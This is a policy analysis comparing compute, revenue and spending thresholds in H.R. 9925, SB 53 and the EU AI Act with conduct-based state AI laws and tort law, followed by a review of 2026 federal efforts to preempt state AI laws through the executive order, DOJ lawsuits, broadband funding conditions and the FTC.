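| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; critical safety incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Frontier AI framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
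| Very large frontier developer | Over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A developer must meet both money tests to move up a tier. The totals include affiliates, and the 36-month period moves forward on the first day of each month. A company could therefore become large in March and stop being large a year later, as old spending drops out.

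Spread evenly, the "large" tests come to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. The "very large" tests come to about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. SB 53 looks only at revenue, and only at the preceding calendar year, where its threshold is $500 million. The two laws can therefore disagree in either direction:

- A laboratory with $30 million in annual revenue and $500 million in annual AI spending is large under H.R. 9925 but not under SB 53.
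- A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $250 million in annual AI spending is large under SB 53. Under H.R. 9925 it stays in the lowest tier, because its spending over 36 months is only $750 million.

The sponsors changed these tests over the summer. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the draft's threshold for a large developer at more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill has no revenue minimum for the lowest tier and adds the spending tests. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in the announcement that linking coverage to research investment would spare smaller innovators. The tiers may change again, because Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but not the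 full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

"AI-related development expenditures" covers money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, not only frontier models. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software would count, although the carmaker would be covered only if it had also trained a frontier model. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running models for customers.

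#### Duties of every frontier developer

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers much the same basic facts as the reports required by state laws, plus any assessments of catastrophic risk the developer made under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report. If the release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and publish it later.

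The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Unlike the state laws, the bill treats the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

The bill also sets civil penalties for frontier developers of every size, while the state laws penalise only large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

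The Secretary of Commerce can also issue emergency orders to any frontier developer, restricting a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days but can be renewed on a new finding. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

#### Duties of large developers

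A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could prevent a developer from writing one too vague to violate. The yearly independent audit resembles the one in Illinois.

The developer must also register each year, pay a fee and list its main owners. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, ten times the daily penalty in New York and Illinois. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.

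The framework and audit are due one year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after the developer first becomes large, whichever is later.

#### Duties of very large developers

A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The yearly audit covers only whether the developer followed its own framework, while this organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Reasonable assessors could disagree widely, since they must weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

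The organisation must report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the organisation then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill doesn't itself require developers to adopt the recommendations, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. It also protects a licensed organisation from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may attract more assessors, but a careless one would mainly risk losing its licence.

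### Laboratories without revenue

A developer needs revenue as well as spending to reach the upper tiers, although the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes them only as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". A laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. It needs no framework, auditor or registration, and it doesn't have to report regularly on internal use.

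The revenue threshold exempts the laboratories for which internal reports would be most useful. Companies have to publish transparency reports when they release models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself may never have to publish one for it. The government would then learn about the model only through an incident report or a tip. SB 53 has the same gap because it also uses revenue to identify large developers.

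The spending test already protects most startups from costs they can't pay, because few startups without much money will spend $1 billion in 36 months. The $50 million revenue test also protects them, but dropping it would close the gap and affect few small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute takes this approach, although its $1 billion threshold applies to a single year.

A company could also deliberately keep its revenue below $50 million. A commercial developer would have little reason to give up sales to avoid an audit, but a laboratory that plans to sell no products until it has built a far more capable system would lose nothing by staying under the threshold.

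### Affiliates, restructuring and inflation

Adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold could let a developer avoid the law by putting its research in one company and its sales in another, so that neither meets both tests. The affiliate rules are meant to prevent this by adding the companies' figures together. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators have dealt with similar evasion in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also expect so few companies to be near the threshold that evasion would be obvious.

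Read literally, H.R. 9925's definition of an affiliate leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The definition covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", and entities that are controlled or under common control through that intermediary. A court would probably reject such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or".

If a conglomerate spins off its laboratory to its shareholders as an independent company, the two may no longer be under common control. The bill doesn't specify whether the conglomerate's earlier revenue would still count for the rest of the 36 months. Investing in a laboratory without controlling it doesn't make a company an affiliate, so a cloud company could fund a laboratory without adding its own revenue to the total. The laboratory's spending of that money would still count.

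Sales of models create another gap. A company that only buys the finished weights of a frontier model may not be a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. An order under the emergency power binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and normally extends to modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but the definitions of the three tiers have no similar rule.

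Inflation matters less, though it would slowly extend a fixed dollar threshold to smaller companies. At 3 percent a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. The Under Secretary could correct for this by raising H.R. 9925's dollar thresholds but, as with compute, couldn't lower them if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

### Counting users

California's SB 942, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes as the state's watermarking law for AI content, uses a user threshold. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. The provider must offer a free tool for detecting the system's output and put hidden markers in the images, video and audio it generates.

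Compute would be a strange way to set the scope of a law like SB 942, because an image generator can take very little compute to train and still produce convincing fakes that spread widely. SB 942 covers such a generator once enough people use it, but does not cover a far larger model with a few thousand users.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a higher threshold for online platforms and search engines: an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates services that reach it as "very large", and they must then assess and reduce risks to society and pay for a yearly independent audit. These duties cost far more than a watermark, which helps explain why the threshold is 45 times as high. The act is aimed at services that spread or search for information, so a chatbot with 45 million users doesn't automatically fall under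 it.

User thresholds suit harms that grow with the audience, such as fake images or bad medical advice. They are a poor guide to the risks that the frontier laws address, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even with one malicious user. User numbers can also be hard to measure. Nobody can reliably count the people who download an open model and run it on their own computers, and a developer that sells access to 200 companies might have 200 customers while those companies' apps reach 100 million people.

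### Five invented developers

The table applies SB 53, the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and H.R. 9925 to five imaginary developers, each of which offers its model in California and the EU.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading laboratory:** 5 × 10^26 model, $20 billion in annual revenue, $30 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer | Systemic risk presumed | Very large frontier developer |
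| **Laboratory with no revenue:** 3 × 10^26 model | Frontier developer, not large | Systemic risk presumed | Frontier developer, lowest tier |
| **Growing laboratory:** 2 × 10^26 model, $120 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Frontier developer, not large | Systemic risk presumed | Large frontier developer |
| **Conglomerate:** 6 × 10^25 model, $80 billion in annual revenue, $12 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Not covered | Systemic risk presumed | Not covered |
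| **Start-up:** fine-tunes an open 3 × 10^26 model with 10^23 operations | Not covered | Normally not covered | Probably not covered |

The money tests in the two American columns apply only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations, so they affect how many duties a developer has but don't cover any developer that compute would miss. The EU covers the conglomerate only because the EU's compute threshold is lower. Among the proposals here, only a stand-alone test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover the conglomerate because of its spending, provided it spent more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI.

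If the conglomerate began training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would become a very large frontier developer under H.R. 9925, even though its finances hadn't changed. If this happened after the bill's initial deadline, it would have 90 days to hire a verification organisation.

H.R. 9925 would require the growing laboratory to have a framework, an audit and registration, which SB 53 does not. The laboratory with no revenue would have similar basic duties under both, but it could be fined for ignoring them only under the federal bill. If it used its model only internally, it might not have to publish a transparency report under either, and the EU rules might not apply because it hadn't put the model on the European market.

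The start-up falls outside all three, in Europe usually because its fine-tuning uses far less than one-third of the original compute. This is reasonable if it is teaching the model to summarise contracts, but less so if 10^23 operations are enough to remove the model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing thresholds because they regulate developers but largely leave open who else may obtain a model's abilities.

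*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes two ways to deal with such a start-up. The law could require the start-up to test the modified model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents, or require the original developer to build in safeguards and limit certain modifications. The second option would spare thousands of small companies but is hard to apply to an open model, because the original developer can't control what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

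## How do duties based on conduct differ from duties based on size?

A start-up that fine-tunes an open model usually falls below every threshold described so far, but it still has conduct-based duties, such as following rules on using AI to rank job applicants or offering it as a companion.

A hypothetical company has 15 employees and $4 million in annual revenue. It trains a general-purpose chatbot model with 2 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $2 million at Clark's prices, and releases it across the United States. A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital group's network and shut down its computers, costing the hospitals $20 million.

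### What triggers each duty

The table covers five statutes and three older bodies of law. The Colorado entries come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The entry for the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) comes from the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). The entry for SB 243 comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

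| Law | Who must comply | When the duty begins | What the enforcer must prove | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (never took effect) | Developers and users of AI that is a substantial factor in important decisions about people | When a company supplies or uses the system | Lack of reasonable care against discrimination, or missing documents | Attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and users of AI that materially influences such decisions | When a company supplies the system or uses it in a decision, from 2027 | A missing notice, explanation, record or review | Attorney general |
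| Texas's TRAIGA | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | During development | A prohibited intention | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot | Before the chatbot talks to users | A violation that injured the person suing | Injured people |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone who releases generative AI to the public | Before release | A missing or inadequate summary of training data | No one named in the law |
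| Negligence | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Before any harm, but a claim needs an injury | Carelessness that caused the injury | Injured people |
| Product liability | Makers and sellers of products | When the product goes on sale | A defect that caused the injury | Injured people |
| Consumer protection | Businesses dealing with the public | When the business advertises or sells | A deceptive or unfair practice | State and federal officials, and often consumers |

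### Decisions about people in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act concerned "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers and "deployers" (the companies using the AI) to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* notes that, unlike the state's privacy law, the act applied regardless of how many consumers a company affected.

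Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and relies mainly on notices. It covers AI whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants.

The developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system and, if a decision goes against someone, explain within 30 days what role the AI played. That person can correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider, as far as commercially reasonable. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*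 (2026) notes.

The attorney general can enforce the new law without showing that anyone suffered discrimination, because a missing notice is a violation in itself. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that it can fix, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. People can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer.

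SB 26-189 potentially covers every employer, lender and landlord in Colorado that uses such software. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. With so little money, the state will probably investigate few companies.

### Intent in Texas

TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove that intent. The ban on infringing constitutional rights is narrower still, because it applies only if infringement was the developer's or deployer's *sole* intent.

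The attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which removes one reason for developers to avoid looking for problems. The attorney general can't collect a penalty over a system that no one has deployed, but the same section also allows injunctions, without expressly limiting them to deployed systems.

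TRAIGA may be more useful for investigations than for penalties. According to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, a single consumer complaint allows the attorney general to demand information about a system, even without reasonable suspicion that the company broke the law. The demand can cover the system's known limitations, safeguards and performance metrics. A small developer can therefore face questions about its model that no threshold law would require it to answer.

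### Chatbots and training data in California

SB 243 applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available in California. A companion chatbot gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes a bot used only for customer service, but a general-purpose assistant could fall within it. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

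The operator must not let the chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Anyone injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen points out that plaintiffs don't have to prove a financial loss and that damages could grow with repeated interactions.

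The 2025 law also required special protections for users the operator "knows" are minors, but did not specify how an operator would know. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaced those protections. Operators must now determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). An operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot and document how it reduces them. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) adds that SB 1119 is the first American law to require independent child safety audits.

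AB 2013, which xAI has also challenged in court, applies to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, even free of charge. The developer must publish a summary of the training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether it includes synthetic data. The law exempts some systems, such as those used only for security or for flying aircraft.

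AB 2013 applies regardless of danger or intent, so the developer of a harmless poetry generator has the same disclosure duty as the developer of a model that can write malware. The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty, so California officials would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

### Law that needs no AI statute

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused an injury. Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a product's dangerous design or inadequate warnings, in some cases even if the company was careful.

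The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI under both theories. They allege that ChatGPT told him about suicide methods, one of which he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). California named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after him, but his parents didn't need it to sue.

Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a "product". In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

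Consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A developer that advertises a model as unable to help hackers, when its own tests show that it can, could face action by a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission. It is harder to bring a case against a developer that says nothing about safety, so this law can discourage voluntary promises.

### What the small developer owes

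The next table applies these laws to the attack on the hospitals.

| Law | Before release | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nothing, if no one intends to use the model for consequential decisions and the company's terms forbid it | Nothing |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Don't design the model to encourage crime | Answer the attorney general's questions if a complaint leads to an investigation |
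| California's SB 243 | Have a self-harm protocol, if the model is a companion chatbot | Nothing about hacking |
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of the training data | Nothing |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care | Pay damages if the hospitals prove their case |
| Product liability | Avoid design defects and warn of dangers | Pay damages if the hospitals prove a defect that caused losses the law covers |
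| Consumer protection | Make no false claims about safety | Face penalties or a court order if it made false claims |
| SB 53 and H.R. 9925 | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these statutes requires the company to test for hacking ability before release or to report the attack afterwards. General law might give the company reason to test, but no official would check whether it had.

The hospitals would also have a difficult negligence case. They would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested the model or blocked the requests, and that doing so would have stopped the attack or reduced the damage. The company could reply that the criminal would have used a different model. It could also argue that a stranger's deliberate crime relieves it of responsibility, although this defence is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely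 financial losses, so a patient injured because the hospital's systems were down might have a better claim than the hospital.

Suppose instead that the same company had used investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 would require a transparency report, but no framework or risk assessment, because the company's revenue is far below $500 million. The attack might not count as a critical safety incident, since the harm is far below $1 billion or 50 casualties.

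A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a framework, and the state could fine it for ignoring its own commitments on cyberattacks. SB 53 would therefore impose the most duties in this case if the model came from a large developer, even though the same help from a small developer's model would harm the hospitals just as much.

### Certainty in advance

Companies can tell more easily whether a law covers them when coverage depends on compute or revenue rather than conduct. The small developer knows before training starts that 2 × 10^24 operations is a fiftieth of SB 53's threshold, so no reasonable counting method would bring it under the law.

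Conduct can be harder to classify than size. An employer in Colorado that interviews only the 20 applicants its software ranks highest is clearly covered. If a manager reads all 400 applications first and then glances at the scores, the employer might reasonably disagree with the attorney general about whether the scores affected the outcome. The attorney general can issue rules with examples and presumptions, which should settle the common cases.

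A company can also know that a law applies to it without knowing what the law requires. Negligence law applies to practically everyone, but a company may learn only from a jury, years later, what reasonable care meant. It is less certain which operators SB 243 covers, but those it does cover can read a short list of duties. TRAIGA gives an honest developer the most certainty, because the developer knows what it intended, though it may still have to persuade a court.

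### The burden on small firms

Threshold laws exempt small companies by design, but conduct laws usually impose the same tasks on companies of every size, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. OpenAI, which publicly supported SB 1119, can easily afford an independent audit, while a 15-person company might have to delay its product to pay for one. The smaller company could avoid most of the new duties by excluding children, but it would still have to determine users' ages.

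A developer that knows where its training data came from can easily comply with AB 2013. Compliance is harder for a company that fine-tunes another company's model, because the original developer may have disclosed little about the training data.

Apart from insurance, liability costs a small company little until something goes wrong, and then it can be ruinous. The hospitals' $20 million loss equals five years of the developer's revenue. Under SB 243, if 2,000 users could each prove one violation that injured them, the minimum damages would be $2 million, or half a year's revenue. The 60-day cure periods in Colorado and Texas protect small companies from paying for honest mistakes, but they also let any company wait for a warning before it complies.

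### Acting before the harm

Conduct-based duties can apply before anyone is injured, because a legislature can attach a preventive duty to any activity it can describe. SB 243 bars operators from running a chatbot until they have a protocol, and SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before release.

Legislators writing a duty based on conduct have to describe the activity, which is hard to do before someone has been hurt. California, for example, wrote Adam's Law after Adam Raine's death. SB 53 requires large developers to look for catastrophic risks in whatever they build next, so it could prompt a warning about an ability no legislator had thought of. Its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow but isn't tied to a particular product.

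A legislature could close the gap in the hospital case by requiring anyone who releases a capable general-purpose model to test it for hacking ability. It would then have to define "capable", which brings back the circularity that compute thresholds were meant to avoid. Applying the duty to every model would avoid this, but would require thousands of people who publish small or slightly modified models to run security tests.

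Liability can also influence a developer before any harm occurs, because the developer would rather pay for testing than for damages. This works poorly for small companies with dangerous models. A company with $4 million in assets can lose only $4 million, whether an attack using its model causes $20 million or $2 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Mandatory insurance would help, but none of these laws requires it.

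### Resistance to evasion

A developer can stay under a compute threshold and keep a dangerous ability by distilling a larger model or relying on extra inference. A well-drafted conduct rule is harder to avoid because it covers the conduct whatever the model's size. For example, SB 26-189 still applies to an employer that switches to a smaller model if that model ranks job applicants.

Companies can still change how they describe a product. SB 26-189 excludes a general-purpose chatbot if no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A developer could add that ban to its terms and let customers ignore it. A customer that intends to use the chatbot for hiring would probably still be covered, because its own intention defeats the exclusion, but the developer would owe it no documentation.

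TRAIGA is easier to avoid because it requires intent, and few companies put an intention to encourage crime in writing. The small developer in the hospital case may have been reckless, but that isn't enough to violate TRAIGA. Negligence law would cover reckless conduct whatever the developer called its product. But a company can still frustrate a negligence claim by keeping its assets elsewhere or dissolving before the plaintiffs can collect.

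### Laws that combine conduct and size

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule and the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois regulate conduct, but they apply only to companies that have passed 10^26 operations.

If an engineer at the small developer lost her job after warning that the model could help hackers, these whistleblower protections would not help her. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law, but releasing a risky model may not be illegal. If the company lied to customers about the danger, consumer protection law could apply. It could also apply to a frontier developer that did the same but was too small for SB 53's civil penalties.

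Some conduct laws exempt small firms from part of their requirements. Colorado's 2024 act would have excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management programme, the impact assessment and a public statement. To qualify, they would have had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and pass on any suitable assessment from the developer. They would still have owed consumers reasonable care and notice of the AI's role. SB 26-189 has no exemption based on the number of employees, perhaps because its duties are lighter.

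California's AB 2, which Newsom signed with SB 1119, goes further and makes size part of a negligence rule. Large social media companies face penalties of up to $1 million for each child they negligently harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. A small platform that does the same doesn't face that penalty, but the child's family can still sue it for negligence.

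## Can state AI laws be displaced without an act of Congress?

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements. By the end of November 2026, no court appeared to have struck down a state AI law as a result. In October, however, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a Minnesota law at the request of Elon Musk's xAI. Lawmakers in Virginia and Utah had already backed away from AI bills under federal pressure.

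### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), lists three objections to state laws: they create 50 different sets of rules, they push companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and they sometimes regulate conduct in other states.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, objected within days, writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also includes the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so if California sued a developer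 under SB 53, the developer couldn't use the order as a defence.

The order therefore assigned tasks to agencies. The table draws on the order's text and on the review of progress in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

| Step | Agency | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
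| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June |
| Bar states on the list from some broadband money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No notice by 22 June |
| Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| Explain when federal consumer law preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Draft on 1 July |

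The Commerce Department's list must include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", which mainly means anti-discrimination rules like Colorado's. It must also include laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The state frontier laws are obvious candidates for the second category because they mostly require disclosure.

The order also commissioned a legislative proposal for Congress that must not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law.

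### The Justice Department's task force

The task force could argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. These are ordinary legal claims, and the order doesn't make any of them stronger. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, points out that a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time and that the department has a harder time when it sues without a private company as plaintiff.

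xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to stop it from enforcing its 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Jung calls this the task force's first win and reports that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later. But the state had already agreed to the pause, and according to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the two suits. The court's order is therefore poor evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

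PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the replacement passed the state House 57–6 on 9 May. That was a month after xAI sued. The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but they probably sped up a retreat from the act that had already begun. Governor Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

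Minnesota's legislature voted 197–1 to ban AI "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban became law on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, days before it was due to take effect. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He didn't decide whether the law violated the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

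A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2 October 2026). This is the most concrete loss for a state so far, although a temporary order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The ban regulates conduct and has no size threshold, so leaving out such thresholds doesn't protect a state law from a constitutional challenge.

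An October memorandum merged the original task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The original task force's only job was to challenge state laws. The new one has six jobs, including coordinating criminal cases against people who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also coordinates the civil suits the department brings, so it could still take a state to court.

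### Broadband money and the missing list

The federal broadband programme, BEAD, gives states money to build internet networks. States expected to have some left over for other purposes, and the order tells the Commerce Department to withhold these "non-deployment funds" from states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows. It also tells other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing an agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

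The legal theory is that the government may attach conditions to money it offers. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress wrote that condition into a statute, and the Court linked it to safe travel on the highways. But Congress didn't write a condition about AI laws into the broadband programme, so a state could argue that the Commerce Department has no power to add one.

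AI rules are also less closely related to rural internet cables than drinking is to driving. Perhaps for this reason, the order requires the department's notice to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects.

No court has had to consider these arguments, because a state can't easily challenge a condition that the department hasn't yet imposed. But the threat of one may already have deterred some legislation. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation this year, even though the department had missed its deadline.

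The delay has also held up the FCC, which was supposed to consider a reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace the incident and transparency reporting requirements in state frontier AI laws. The FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers, and its main statute concerns communications by wire and radio.

### The FTC's deception theory

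Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement that applies this ban to AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the draft starts from the idea that AI companies have promised users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal breaks that promise.

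The draft then applies this reasoning to state law. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and, fearing liability under Colorado law, adjusts the scores so that fewer older applicants are rejected. If it still advertises the scores as the most accurate available, the FTC would say that it has deceived employers and that obeying Colorado law is no excuse. On this theory, a state law that requires such deception conflicts with the FTC Act and is displaced by implication.

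*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that the FTC can't preempt state law with a policy statement, and that only Congress can make the change the administration wants.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with about 20 other attorneys general, cites *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it. A formal FTC regulation might meet that test, but a policy statement only describes how the agency reads an existing law. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause.

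TechFreedom (2026) also makes this objection, though it has criticised the patchwork of state laws. It wrote that Section 5 preempts no state law by its terms, and argued that state consumer laws remain valid unless they conflict with federal law so directly that the two can't both stand.

That standard is a serious problem for the FTC, because the draft itself describes a way to obey both laws. A company can avoid deceiving anyone by telling users, prominently and repeatedly, what its system aims to do. The seller of the hiring software could adjust its scores for Colorado and tell employers it had done so.

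The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could respond that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 even when a company can comply with both, because the state laws encourage changes that are hard to disclose fully. The firm also notes that it is unclear whether a general statement that a system follows anti-discrimination law would be enough disclosure. But the difficulty of writing a good disclosure seems a weak reason to set aside a state statute, especially Colorado's new one, which relies mainly on notices. The FTC objects that the new law may still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

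EPIC also disputes that obeying the law could be deceptive at all, and the attorneys general think most customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, adds that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI answers are accurate enough. ACLU (2026) calls the draft "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law regulation of AI". Moriarty (2026) says in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the draft doesn't even make a meaningful argument for implied preemption.

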